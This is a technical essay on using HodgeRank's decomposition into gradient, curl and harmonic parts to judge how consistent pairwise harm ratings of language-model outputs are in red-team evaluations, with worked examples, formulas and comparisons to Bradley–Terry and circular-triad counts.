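D is clearly the least harmful. Its score is at least 2.75 below the others, and the leftovers on its three comparisons are no larger than 0.25. The scores don't establish the order of A, B and C, because they differ by only 0.25 or 0.5, while the leftovers on those pairs are 1.5 or more. The scores even put A above C, although the raters found C worse.

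A small change in the data would alter that order. A comes first only because the link from C to A is the weakest in the circle. If that link's value were 2 instead of 1, A, B and C would all score 0.75. If it were 3, the order would reverse, with C at 1, B at 0.75 and A at 0.5. D would stay at −2.25 in both cases.

Computing the cyclic component from the triangles gives the same result. The curl is 5 around A, B and C, 2 around A, B and D, 2 around B, C and D, and −1 around A, C and D. On a complete graph with equal weights, the cyclic component on a pair is the sum of the curls of the triangles that contain it, divided by n. For A over B, that is (5 + 2)/4, or 1.75. The squared size of the whole cyclic component is the sum of the squared curls divided by n, which is (25 + 4 + 4 + 1)/4, or 8.5.

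Only one of the four triangles is circular, but all four have some curl. For example, the raters put A over B by 2 and B over D by 3, which implies A over D by 5, but they put A over D by only 3.

Counting circular triads misses these differences in strength. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses an older index, the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible. The paper describes the index as a summary of the size of the curl, with values near 1 meaning negligible curl. But the index tracks the curl only loosely when judgments vary in strength. The four outputs have one circular triad out of a possible two, so their index is 0.5. If all three links in that triad had a value of 0.1, the index would still be 0.5, but the cyclic share would drop from 23.6% to 0.1%.

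### Checking individual pairs

The order of some pairs can be unreliable even when the cyclic share is small. Jiang and colleagues check individual pairs with the relative curl, which is the curl of a triangle divided by three times the gap between the scores of two of its outputs. If its absolute value is above 1, the average flow around the triangle is larger than the gap, and the order of the two outputs is doubtful. In the four-output example, the relative curl for A over B in the triangle with C is 5/(3 × 0.25), or about 6.7. For comparisons with D, it never exceeds 0.25.

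They tried this check on six films from a large set of Netflix ratings. They compared two films only through customers who had rated both in the same month, because the average ratings of the films had drifted over the years. When the edge flow was the share of customers who preferred one film minus the share who preferred the other, the cyclic share was just 0.30%. (The 2008 version omits the percent sign, which makes the figure look a hundred times larger.)

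Yet the order of two of the films, *October Sky* and *Witness*, was unreliable. Their scores were 0.111 and 0.107, and the relative curl for the pair was 3.6 in one triangle and 4.1 in another. Their order also reversed when Jiang and colleagues computed the edge flow from differences or ratios of ratings instead. A red team that wants to say which of two similar outputs is worse should therefore check the residual for that pair as well as the overall share.

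### Loops without triangles

The harmonic part is easiest to see in a ring. Suppose raters compare six outputs, A to F, but only in the pairs A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and F–A. They judge the first output in each pair to be worse, always with a value of 1. Each output is then judged worse in one comparison and less bad in the other, so its divergence is zero and all six scores are equal. The gradient part is therefore zero, and the curl part is also zero because the graph contains no triangles. The whole flow is harmonic and the cyclic share is 100%, even though there are no circular triads to count.

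If the raters also compare A with C, D and E, the new links cut the ring into four triangles. The flow around the ring adds up to 6, and so do the curls of the four triangles, because each new link belongs to two triangles and cancels out. The average curl is therefore 1.5, whatever the raters decide about the new pairs. The inconsistency that was harmonic now appears as curl.

A flow on a complete graph has no harmonic part. When raters have compared every pair of items, any loop can be split into triangles. If every triangle has zero curl, the flow around every loop sums to zero, so the flow is a gradient, meaning that differences between the items' scores reproduce it exactly. A harmonic flow has zero curl on every triangle, so on a complete graph it must be a gradient. But a harmonic flow is also perpendicular to every gradient, which here includes itself, so it must be zero.

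Whether a cyclic flow counts as curl or harmonic depends partly on the analyst. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (2025) gives the example of a circle of three alternatives. Its flow is curl if the analyst treats the triangle as filled in and harmonic if the analyst treats it as a hole, but the total cyclic share is the same either way. HodgeRank fills in every triangle whose three pairs have data.

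Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem about random graphs to argue that harmonic flow is very unlikely except at certain intermediate densities of comparisons. In their Netflix data, comparisons were dense even though about 99% of the possible ratings were missing. Fewer than 0.22% of the pairs of films had no comparison.

Comparisons in red teaming can be much sparser. Suppose there are 800 replies and about 50 randomly chosen comparisons per reply, which is roughly the design that Canesse and colleagues used. About 4% of the compared pairs then belong to no triangle. Any inconsistency on those pairs is harmonic, so checking triangles would miss it.

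### What curl and harmonic flow suggest about a ranking

Jiang and colleagues interpret curl as local inconsistency and harmonic flow as global inconsistency. If most of the cyclic component is curl, they say, the order of closely ranked items, such as the 27th, 28th and 29th, is unreliable, but the order of items far apart, such as the 4th, 60th and 100th, can be trusted. In their example, gourmets cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A large harmonic component would cast doubt on the whole ranking.

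The four outputs fit this reading well, since the inconsistency is among A, B and C, and D is clearly apart from them. But Jiang and colleagues offer the reading only as a rough guide. It can fail because "local" means only that a loop has three links, and those links can join outputs at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose five outputs are spaced one point apart in harm, and every comparison matches that spacing except the one between the most harmful output and the mildest. The most harmful should win by 4 points, but raters judge the mildest worse by 0.5. The cyclic share is 35%, and all of it is curl because the graph is complete. Yet the largest leftover by far, meaning the part of a comparison that the fitted ranking doesn't explain, is between the top and bottom of the original scale. When raters have compared every pair, harmonic flow is always zero, so its absence is no evidence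 that a ranking is sound at large scale. The leftovers on individual pairs are a better guide.

*Who's Number 1?* (Austin, 2012) applied the method to a college football season in which 120 teams had played 683 games, counting each win as 1 regardless of the margin. The whole flow had a size of 26.13, the gradient part 18.17, the curl part 16.9 and the harmonic part 8.17. The squares of the three parts add up to the square of the whole, about 330 + 286 + 67 = 683. The cyclic share, which combines the curl and harmonic parts, was therefore (286 + 67) / 683, or about 52%.

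Austin considered the harmonic part modest enough to allow some confidence in the ranking. Surprisingly, the ranking placed Oklahoma, which had lost two games, above the undefeated Texas Christian. The large curl part is less concerning because some of the 52% comes from counting every win as 1. Under that rule, the curl of a triangle can only be 1 or 3 in size, so even a triangle with a perfectly clear order has some curl. Only 122 of the season's 965 triangles were circular.

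### How the scores compare with Bradley–Terry scores

For the four-output example, with equal numbers of votes per pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B, C and D scores of about 0.94, 0.75, 0.56 and −2.26. HodgeRank's scores were 1, 0.75, 0.5 and −2.25, so a table of Elo-style scores would look much the same. HodgeRank's main advantage here is that it also returns the cyclic component.

The two methods agree exactly when the log-odds are additively consistent. Otherwise they can differ, because HodgeRank fits the log-odds and Bradley–Terry fits the probabilities of the votes. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that when preferences are intransitive, a Bradley–Terry fit may not recover the gradient component, even from a complete and balanced set of win–loss comparisons.

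The methods can disagree even about which output is worst, and even when the votes contain no cycle. Suppose raters vote 100 times on each pair of three outputs. A beats C 99 times, B beats C 80 times, and B beats A 60 times. B has 140 wins and A has 139, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first. But the log-odds for A over C are 4.6, which raises A's row average to 1.40, against 0.60 for B. HodgeRank therefore ranks A first, even though most raters called B worse than A.

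Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of weakness in the Borda count, which does not always rank an item first when it beats every other. Kemeny's rule, which selects the order that contradicts the fewest votes, always ranks such an item first. But finding that order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and the rule does not account for how strong the preferences are. A red team that cares mostly about which output a majority finds worst should check the direct comparisons before relying on either set of scores.

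### Computing the decomposition

Fitting scores to n outputs takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations. For 800 outputs, that is about half a billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. Subtracting the fitted gaps from the observed ones then gives the cyclic share with almost no extra computation.

Separating curl from harmonic flow can take far more computation. The number of triangles grows with n³, and solving a system of equations that size takes on the order of n⁹ operations. With 100 outputs, there can be 161,700 triangles, and that number cubed is about 4 quadrillion. But this worst case arises when almost every pair is compared, and on a complete graph the separation is unnecessary because the harmonic part is zero. For sparse data, Hirani and colleagues found that many standard iterative solvers, which approach the answer in steps, worked well on small and medium-sized problems.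 Algebraic multigrid, a popular method for physics simulations, was generally not competitive.

Scorio, an open-source Python library, includes a HodgeRank function. Users can choose between an edge flow based on vote shares and one based on log-odds. The log-odds version adds half a vote to each side, since a unanimous result would otherwise have infinite log-odds. The function can weight pairs by the number of comparisons or treat them all equally. Its optional diagnostics include the size of the leftover flow relative to the whole. Squaring this number gives the cyclic share. For the four-output example, the function would return 0.486, which squares to 0.236. The function does not separate the leftover flow into curl and harmonic parts.

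Scorio was designed to rank models on tests, so its input is a table of right and wrong answers. A red team with direct votes on pairs would have to supply its own edge flow and weights, but the rest of the calculation is the same. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) used the library to compare 72 ranking methods on 20 language models. They highlight that HodgeRank agreed perfectly with a ranking by average accuracy on two of their four mathematics benchmarks.

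That agreement doesn't test how HodgeRank handles cycles, because with the default settings the edge flow between two models is the difference in their accuracy, which is already a gradient. Direct judgments of harm aren't guaranteed to form a gradient.

Okahara and colleagues provide R code for a related Bayesian model, which also estimates the uncertainty in the gradient and cyclic components. This is useful when each pair has only a few votes, because a least-squares fit alone gives no margin of error.

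### Whether the cyclic component is error

Jiang and colleagues write that the inconsistencies in the cyclic component are "not necessarily due to error or noise" and may be an inherent feature of the data. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each voter's preferences are consistent, and the preferences of one person who weighs several criteria can form the same cycle. If the cyclic component is large, they see no reason to think that the scores are more informative than the cycles.

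This view is reasonable for harm, since a scam and a stalking guide differ in kind as well as degree. But the decomposition cannot show which explanation is right in a given case, because careless votes and firm convictions that produce the same edge flow also produce the same cyclic component. The edge flow also does not record who cast each vote, so it cannot separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

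Chance alone can also produce a large cyclic component. Okahara and colleagues note that on a complete graph of n outputs, the cyclic component has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent dimensions, while the scores have only n − 1. For ten outputs, the cyclic component has 36 dimensions and the scores have 9, so random votes would fall mostly in the cyclic component.

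## How large a cyclic share has to be before it means anything

There is no fixed percentage above which a cyclic share is too large. The share depends partly on whether the judgments conflict, and partly on how a red team turns votes into numbers, which pairs it compares, which outputs it includes and how many votes it collects. A perfectly consistent ranking can have a share of 30%, and some designs give 0% no matter how badly the judgments conflict.

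### The share that a perfect ranking leaves

Suppose a judge gives one verdict on each pair of outputs, and a red team codes it as +1 if the first output is more harmful and −1 if the second is. If the judge puts A above B, B above C and A above C, additive consistency requires a value of 2 for A over C, but the coding allows only 1. The best-fitting scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The cyclic share is 1/9, or about 11%, even though the judge's verdicts are transitive.

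Longer lists have a larger share. On a complete graph of n outputs, the squared size of the cyclic component is the sum of the squared curls divided by n. With this coding, each curl is 3 in size for a circular triad and 1 otherwise, so if T of the triangles are circular, the squared curls add up to

n(n−1)(n−2)/6 + 8T

Dividing by n, and then by the squared size of the whole flow, which is n(n−1)/2, gives

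cyclic share = (n−2)/(3n) + 16T/(n²(n−1))

Without any circular triads, the share is (n−2)/(3n). That is 27% for 10 outputs, and it approaches 33% as the list grows.

For a complete set of single verdicts, then, the cyclic share adds nothing to a count of circular triads. The count is much older. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed it in 1940 as a measure of a judge's consistency, and it requires only each output's number of wins. In a triple without a circle, exactly one output beats the other two. So the number of such triples is the number of ways to pick an output and two others that it beat. If output i has w_i wins,

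T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

In the earlier four-output example, A, B and C win two comparisons each and D wins none, so T = 4 − 3 = 1. This calculation works only with one verdict per pair, because circles cannot be identified from totals of repeated votes.

Kendall and Babington Smith also devised the coefficient of consistency, 1 − T/T_max. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, give the maximum, T_max, as (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. These limits assume that the judge never declares a tie. If ties are allowed, all four triples among four outputs can be inconsistent, rather than at most two, according to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017).

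When each pair gets a single verdict, curl can be substantial even if the coefficient is exactly 1, so Pokharel and colleagues are wrong to read a coefficient near 1 as negligible curl. Their complete comparisons of triage cases used 30 items, and a perfect order of 30 items has a cyclic share of 31%, all of it curl.

### Codings that use the size of the majority

When a red team has several votes per pair, it can choose how to code them, and that choice can double the cyclic share. The table applies three codings to the four-output example, whose majorities are about 73%, 88% and 95%.

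| Coding | Values for the three majorities | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1, 2, 3 | 23.6% |
| Share of votes for, minus share against | 0.46, 0.76, 0.91 | 34.7% |
| Majority verdict only | 1, 1, 1 | 50.0% |

A difference in vote shares can't exceed 1, so it understates large gaps. If the raters are unanimous on every pair, it gives the same values as single verdicts, and a perfect order again has a cyclic share of 11% to 33%. If the votes on every pair are close to evenly split, using vote shares instead of log-odds changes the cyclic share much less, because the difference in vote shares is then about half the log-odds, and multiplying a whole flow by a constant doesn't change its cyclic share.

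The way comparisons are coded can change the cyclic share severalfold, even when every share is small. Jiang and colleagues used the same customers' ratings of the six Netflix films each time and found a cyclic share of 0.30% with vote shares, 0.77% with differences between ratings and 1.15% with ratios of ratings.

Log-odds have no upper limit, so a ranking that fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly has a cyclic share of 0%. But the share in log-odds can be large even without a circle, as in the 90/90/60 case. There the curl is 3.99 and the flow's squared size is 9.82, so the share is 3.99²/(3 × 9.82), or 54%.

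With three outputs, the cyclic share must exceed 1/3 if the comparisons form a circle, because the three values around the loop then have the same sign and the square of their sum is larger than the sum of their squares. Without a circle, the share can be at most 2/3, which happens when A beats B and B beats C by equal amounts while A and C tie. A share between 1/3 and 2/3 could therefore come from either kind of triad. With more than three outputs, there can be a circle even when the share is close to zero.

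The share is also a ratio, so it does not show how strong the conflict is. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) compares two sets of three competitors. In the first, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 51% of the time. The cyclic share is 100%, but the cyclic component has a size of only 0.07 because every contest is nearly even. In the second, A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time. There is no cycle and the share is 66%, but the cyclic component has a size of about 5.3. A red team should therefore report the size of the cyclic component as well as its share, because the share alone can make a set of near-ties look like a severe conflict.

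### What coin flips would give

If a judge flipped a coin for each pair, the expected cyclic share would depend on how many loops the comparisons close. Connecting n outputs takes n − 1 links, and single scores can fit any values on those links exactly. Each additional link closes a loop, where the values can conflict. If a judge compares m pairs, there are m − n + 1 independent loops. Coin flips have no tendency to agree with a ranking, so on average their squared size spreads evenly over all m dimensions of the flow. The expected cyclic share is

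(m − n + 1)/m

When the judge compares every pair, this equals 1 − 2/n.

| Outputs, with every pair compared once | Share for a perfect order | Average share for coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 27% | 80% |
| 30 | 31% | 93% |
| 100 | 33% | 98% |

A share of 33% is therefore the average for coin flips on three outputs, but close to the lowest possible value for a hundred.

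Dividing the observed cyclic share by the coin-flip average makes lists of different lengths easier to compare. When every pair gets exactly one verdict, this ratio is (1 + 8r)/3, where r is the fraction of triples that are circular. A perfect order has no circular triples, so its ratio is 1/3 at any length. Coin flips make a quarter of all triples circular on average, so their average ratio is 1.

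The coefficient of consistency needs a similar correction because its average for coin flips is above zero. For n outputs, that average is 3/(n+1) when n is odd and 3/(n+2) when n is even, which gives 0.25 for 10 outputs. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports 0.1 for random predictions on 30 items, which agrees with this formula. A coefficient of 0.25 would be unremarkable for 10 outputs but strong evidence of some order among 30, where coin flips rarely give a coefficient more than about 0.05 from the average.

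The formula for coin flips also applies when a judge compares only some of the pairs. For Austin's football season of 683 games between 120 teams, coin flips would give an average cyclic share of about 83%, so the actual share of 52% shows much more order than chance would produce. For 800 replies with about 50 comparisons each, the coin-flip average would be 96%.

Some red teams may save effort by comparing every output with one baseline, such as a standard harmful reply. This takes n − 1 comparisons and forms no loops, so the cyclic share is 0% whatever the judgments are. The judge might put A above B, B above C and C above A if asked, but this design does not include all three comparisons. A report that cites the 0% as evidence of consistency would be wrong.

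The baseline design guarantees a cyclic share of 0%, but it also gives less reliable scores for the same number of votes. In *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs*, Osting, Xiong and colleagues (2015) measure how stable a design's scores are under noise by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, the matrix used to fit the scores. Higher values mean more stable scores. Suppose a red team collects 45 votes on ten outputs, one of them the baseline. The value is 5 if each of the other nine outputs is compared with the baseline five times, and 10 if every possible pair is compared once. If the votes are equally noisy, the estimated gap between two outputs other than the baseline has twice the variance under the baseline design.

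Strang and colleagues show that assigning independent random values to uncompared pairs typically overstates how cyclic the results are. For example, if 15 of the 45 possible pairs of ten outputs are decided by coin flips, the expected cyclic share is 40%. Filling in the other 30 pairs with coin flips raises it to 80%. It is better to leave uncompared pairs out of the calculation.

### How easy comparisons hide a conflict

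The four-output example had a cyclic share of 23.6%. If the red team had left out D, the clearly least harmful output, the share would have been 92.6%. The remaining values around the circle would be 2, 2 and 1, giving a curl of 5. The squared size of the cyclic component would then be 25/3, or 8.33, compared with 9 for the whole flow.

The raters' judgments of A, B and C are the same with or without D. Including D raises the squared size of the cyclic component only from 8.33 to 8.5 but quadruples the squared size of the whole flow, so the cyclic share falls. Adding more outputs like D, each an obvious refusal that loses to A, B and C by 3 and ties with the other refusals, lowers the share further.

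| Refusals added to A, B and C | Squared size of the cyclic component | Squared size of the whole flow | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.33 | 9 | 92.6% |
| 1 | 8.50 | 36 | 23.6% |
| 2 | 8.60 | 63 | 13.7% |
| 10 | 8.85 | 279 | 3.2% |

With ten refusals in the list, the cyclic share is very low, but the scores still don't establish which of the three harmful outputs is worst. This matters in red teaming because a well-defended model refuses most requests. When two models are tested with the same prompts, the safer one can have a much lower cyclic share because it refuses more often, even if raters find its harmful replies just as hard to rank. The remedy is to calculate the share among the harmful outputs alone, or at least to state how many refusals the list contains.

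A theorem by Strang and colleagues describes the effect for outputs drawn at random from a larger population. The values on two links that share an output tend to be correlated, since an output that is more harmful than B is often more harmful than C too. If ρ is this correlation, then the squared size of the cyclic component is, on average, a fraction

(1 − 2ρ) × (m − n + 1)/m

of the squared size of the whole flow. The correlation ranges from 0, when outputs have no overall level of harmfulness, to 1/2, when single scores explain every comparison. A population with a wider spread of average harm has a higher ρ and thus a smaller cyclic share.

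The theorem also supports dividing the cyclic share by the coin-flip average. Suppose average harm accounts for half the variance in the log-odds, and the rest depends on the particular pairing. If raters compare every pair, the expected cyclic share is about 17% for three outputs, 40% for ten and 49% for a hundred. Dividing by the coin-flip average gives 50% in each case. This corrects for the number of outputs but not for adding refusals, which changes the population of outputs.

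Pokharel and colleagues give another example of how the choice of items matters. They assume a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced items, so a longer list covers a wider range. The expected number of circular triads then grows in proportion to the number of items, n, while the largest possible number grows with n³. As the list grows, the coefficient of consistency approaches 1 because most triples contain items that are far apart, even though the judge is no better at distinguishing neighbours.

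### Noise from small numbers of votes

If each of k independent votes on a pair favours one output with probability p, the observed log-odds have a variance of roughly 1/(k × p × (1 − p)). For an evenly matched pair with ten votes, the standard error is about 0.63, so a true tie can easily look like a 65% majority.

When n outputs are compared across m pairs, and the noise in each pair is independent with variance σ², noise adds an average of (n − 1)σ² to the squared size of the gradient component and (m − n + 1)σ² to that of the cyclic component. Strang and colleagues point out that noise therefore tends to make a complete set of comparisons look more cyclic when there are more than four competitors. Suppose ten outputs fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with typical log-odds of about 1. With ten votes per pair, noise alone produces a cyclic share of a little over a quarter. With 100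 votes per pair, the share falls to about 4%.

The cyclic share can be much higher when each pair gets only a single verdict. Suppose 30 outputs have a true order, and a judge picks the more harmful of any two 80% of the time, however far apart they are. A triple becomes circular if the judge errs only on its top and bottom outputs, or errs on both neighbouring pairs but not on the top and bottom. The chance of this is 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8, or 16%. The expected cyclic share is 71%, even though the true order has no circles.

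Unanimous votes need a correction because their log-odds are infinite. Perotti (2025), in *Analysis of the inference of ratings and rankings in complex networks*, describes a common correction that estimates the win rate as (wins + 1)/(comparisons + 2). This gives a 10–0 result log-odds of ln 11, or 2.40. Scorio's half-vote correction gives ln 21, or 3.04.

This smoothing can make consistent judgments look cyclic. Suppose the true log-odds are 4 for A over B, 4 for B over C and 8 for A over C, which is perfectly additive. With ten votes per pair, all three results will be 10–0 about 69% of the time. Smoothing then gives every pair the same value, and the cyclic share is 11% instead of 0%. Repeating the question doesn't fix this if a language-model judge gives the same answer every time. If such a judge ranks 100 outputs in a perfect order, the share is 33% whether the red team asks each question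 once or a thousand times.

Noise in the comparisons does not necessarily spoil the ranking. Perotti tested HodgeRank on simulated items with true ratings of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The value of each comparison was the true difference between the two ratings plus normally distributed noise. Perotti ran the simulations on four kinds of comparison network, including random graphs and networks in which a few items had many links, and averaged the results over 5,000 samples.

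HodgeRank recovered the true ranking perfectly until the noise reached a threshold, after which errors increased. The threshold was higher when items had more links but depended little on the number of items. The curl and harmonic parts grew roughly in proportion to the noise, even while the ranking was still perfect. So a cyclic component that comes from noise can leave the ranking correct if the items are far enough apart.

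Adding links raises the expected cyclic share of noisy data, because it closes more loops, but it also makes the ranking more accurate. A red team that chose its design to minimize the cyclic share would therefore end up with worse scores. Perotti's simulations used evenly spaced ratings and equal noise on every pair, so their thresholds do not apply directly to judgments of harm, where some pairs are much harder to compare than others.

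### Testing the share by simulation

A simulation can show whether a cyclic share is larger than a single scale and ordinary noise would produce. It takes five steps.

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.
2. Calculate the cyclic share of the real votes, with a fixed coding and smoothing rule.
3. Use the fitted probabilities to simulate new votes on the same pairs, with the same number of votes per pair.
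4. Calculate the cyclic share of the simulated votes in the same way, and repeat the simulation, say, 1,000 times.
5. Count how often the simulated share is at least as large as the real one.

If only 10 of the 1,000 simulated shares are at least as large as the real one, then noise around a single scale is an unlikely explanation. If 400 are, the real share is consistent with that noise, even if it is 70%. The comparison accounts for coding, design, smoothing and the mix of outputs, because these are the same in the simulated and real votes.

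For three outputs, dividing the curl by its standard error under the fitted model gives a similar answer without a simulation. The table shows this rough calculation for the circle of a scam email (A), a phone-tracking guide (B) and a false health claim (C), and for the 90/90/60 case.

| Votes per pair | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic share | Curl in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
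| 10 | 70% | 70% | 40% | 92% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 54% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 40% | 92% | 6.0 |

With ten votes per pair, noise would produce a curl as large as the circle's about 6% of the time, so the circle is weak evidence against a single scale despite its 92% cyclic share. With 100 votes per pair and the same percentages, noise is no longer a plausible explanation. The 90/90/60 case has no circle and a much lower share, but it is fairly strong evidence even with ten votes per pair. Because the share can understate a conflict between outputs that also differ clearly in harm, the simulation is worth running with the size of the cyclic component as well.

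A significant result on this test, like one on the test that Tang and colleagues used, may come from a link function of the wrong shape rather than from circular judgments. An insignificant result may only mean that there were too few votes. The simulation also assumes that votes are independent. If ten raters each vote ten times on a pair, their 100 votes carry less information than votes from 100 separate raters, and the simulated shares will vary too little. The test cannot be used on a design without loops, such as comparison with one baseline, because both the real and simulated shares are zero.

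Chatterjee and Bhattacharya use a single verdict on every pair. They treat the outputs as a random sample from a larger population and construct a confidence interval for that population's coefficient of consistency. The interval becomes accurate as the number of outputs grows, whether or not a Bradley–Terry model fits. This would help a red team that wants to generalize beyond the outputs it tested. But the coefficient counts circles caused by noisy verdicts along with those that would persist, so it can be low even when there is an underlying ranking.

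### The cycle ratio in a field study

In *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice*, Bloch and Olckers (2021) used the cyclic share, which they call the cycle ratio, to measure how well HodgeRank scores fitted people's rankings of their neighbours' wealth. In each of 423 Indonesian hamlets, nine households ranked the other eight from poorest to richest, leaving out any they did not know well enough. The researchers coded each report on a pair as +1 or −1 and averaged the reports.

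Most hamlets had a cycle ratio of around 0.15, and ten had ratios above 0.3. When checked against a detailed survey of household consumption, the scores identified poor households about as well as community meetings had. This suggests that a ranking can be useful even with a cycle ratio of 0.15. However, Bloch and Olckers did not report whether the scores were less accurate in hamlets with higher ratios, which one would need to know to choose a cutoff.

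The ten hamlets with high ratios also had sparser social networks, with an average density of 0.25 compared with 0.7 elsewhere. A likely reason for the high ratios is that fewer people could report on each pair, which would make the averages noisier and push them closer to +1 or −1. The smaller number of loops cannot explain the difference, because fewer loops would lower the ratio expected from chance.

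Bloch and Olckers acknowledge that some of the apparent cycles may come from their coding. If every pair in a group of nine were compared and everyone agreed on one order, the ratio would be 7/27, or about 0.26, which is higher than in most of the hamlets. Disagreement about households next to each other in the order can lower it. For example, if 75% of reports put A above B, 75% put B above C and all of them put A above C, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first two add up to the third, so the ratio is zero. Unanimous reports on the same three households would give 0.11.

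## What cycles say about disagreement between raters

Raters who agree with each other can still produce a cycle, and disagreement doesn't always produce one, even with only three outputs. A large cyclic component therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the raters disagree. The examples below code each vote as +1 or −1 and average the votes on each pair, except where raters give scores.

### Consistent raters whose majorities form a circle

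Suppose three raters rank three outputs from most to least harmful, and their orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two raters put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority verdicts form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox. The average vote is 1/3 on each link of the cycle, so all three scores are zero and the cyclic share is 100%.

Disagreement causes this cycle, since the majorities would not form one if all three raters had the same order. But only some kinds of disagreement have this effect. A rater with any of these three orders has a curl of 1 around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, while a rater with any of the other three possible orders (CBA, ACB and BAC) has a curl of −1. The curl of the averaged votes is the average of the raters' curls. If raters split evenly among all six orders, they disagree about as much as they can, but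 every pair is tied and there is no cycle.

If all the raters gave the order ABC, the average curl would also be 1, because votes of +1 and −1 produce some curl even for a consistent ranking. The cyclic component is therefore the same size for unanimous raters as for Condorcet's. The cyclic share rises from 11% to 100% only because the disagreement among Condorcet's raters cancels the gradient component.

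Rankings can also contain a cyclic component when the majority preferences don't form a circle. If three raters rank ABC and two rank BCA, the majorities give the order A, B, C. But B gets the highest Borda score, because nobody ranks it last and two raters rank A last. The cyclic share is 31%. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016), a study of voting methods, attributes such differences between the majority order and the Borda order to "hidden" cycles.

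### Raters who cancel each other out

Now suppose one rater ranks the outputs ABC and another ranks them CBA. They disagree on every pair, so every average is zero. The flow has no cyclic component, and the cyclic share is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

An exact tie is unusual, but averaging hides disagreement just as well when the split is uneven. If 60 raters rank the outputs ABC and 40 rank them CBA, the average vote is 0.2 on each pair and the cyclic share is 11%, the same share as if all 100 raters agreed. A red team that looked only at the cyclic share could not tell two opposed camps from a unanimous group.

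Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, give a version of the decomposition that keeps this information. It splits the individual votes, before any averaging, into five perpendicular parts:

votes = b + u + gradient + curl + harmonic

The part b is position bias, a tendency to pick whichever output appears in a certain place. The part u is each rater's vote on a pair minus the average vote on that pair, so it sums to zero across raters and contains all the disagreement that averaging removes. When votes are +1 or −1, u's share of the votes' total squared size on a pair is 1 minus the square of the average vote, which is 96% for a 60–40 split.

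Xu and colleagues count u as cyclic, because when one rater puts A above B and another puts B above A, their judgments form a two-step loop. Under that definition, disagreement always adds to the cyclic part. But the usual cyclic share describes the averaged flow, which no longer contains u.

### One judge that repeats a circle

A language-model judge might compare each pair 100 times and always put A above B, B above C and C above A. There is only one judge and it never changes its answers, so there is no disagreement, yet the cyclic share is 100%. A judge could do this by weighing different criteria on different pairs, or by favouring whichever output it reads first.

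The cyclic share is the same as for Condorcet's raters. The vote percentages also match if the judge gives each of the three circular verdicts only two-thirds of the time.

A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a circle, so a total of more than two votes per rater shows that at least one rater was inconsistent. In the earlier example of a scam email (A), a phone-tracking guide (B) and a false health claim (C), ten raters cast seven, seven and six votes for the three circular verdicts. That is exactly two per rater, so all ten could have been consistent. If they were, four ranked the outputs ABC, three BCA and three CAB.

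In the 90/90/60 case, ten raters would cast nine votes for A over B, nine for B over C and four for C over A, for a total of 22. A consistent rater can cast at most two of these three votes, so ten consistent raters could cast at most 20, and at least two raters must have contradicted themselves. This check works only if the same raters voted on all three pairs.

### Scores on a number scale

If every rater scores every output, the average difference between two outputs equals the difference between their average scores. The flow is then a pure gradient and cannot contain a cycle, however much the raters disagree. Condorcet's three raters produce a 100% cyclic share when their opinions are recorded as votes. If each instead gives 3 points to the output they rank first, 2 to the second and 1 to the third, every output averages 2 and the flow is zero on every pair.

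This guarantee disappears when each rater scores only some of the outputs.

| | A | B | C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 1 | – | A over B by 1 |
| Rater 2 | – | 2 | 1 | B over C by 1 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | – | 2 | C over A by 1 |

The differences are entirely cyclic, with a cyclic share of 100%. Yet no two raters judged the same pair, so they never contradicted each other directly. The data can't show whether they hold different views or use the numbers differently.

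Something similar happened with the six Netflix films that Jiang and colleagues ranked. For each pair of films, they averaged the rating differences of only those customers who had rated both in the same month. Different pairs therefore drew on different customers, and the averages contained a cyclic component. The averages could not have contained one if every customer had rated all six films in one month.

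### What the cyclic share measures

The table divides the squared size of the individual judgments into disagreement on the same pair (u) and the gradient and cyclic components of the average. The last column is the usual cyclic share, calculated after averaging.

| Judgments | Disagreement on the same pair | Gradient | Cyclic | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters rank ABC | 0% | 89% | 11% | 11% |
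| 60% rank ABC, 40% rank CBA | 96% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 11% |
| Equal numbers rank ABC, BCA and CAB | 89% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Equal numbers rank ABC and CBA | 100% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| One judge repeats a circle | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Three raters each score a different pair | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

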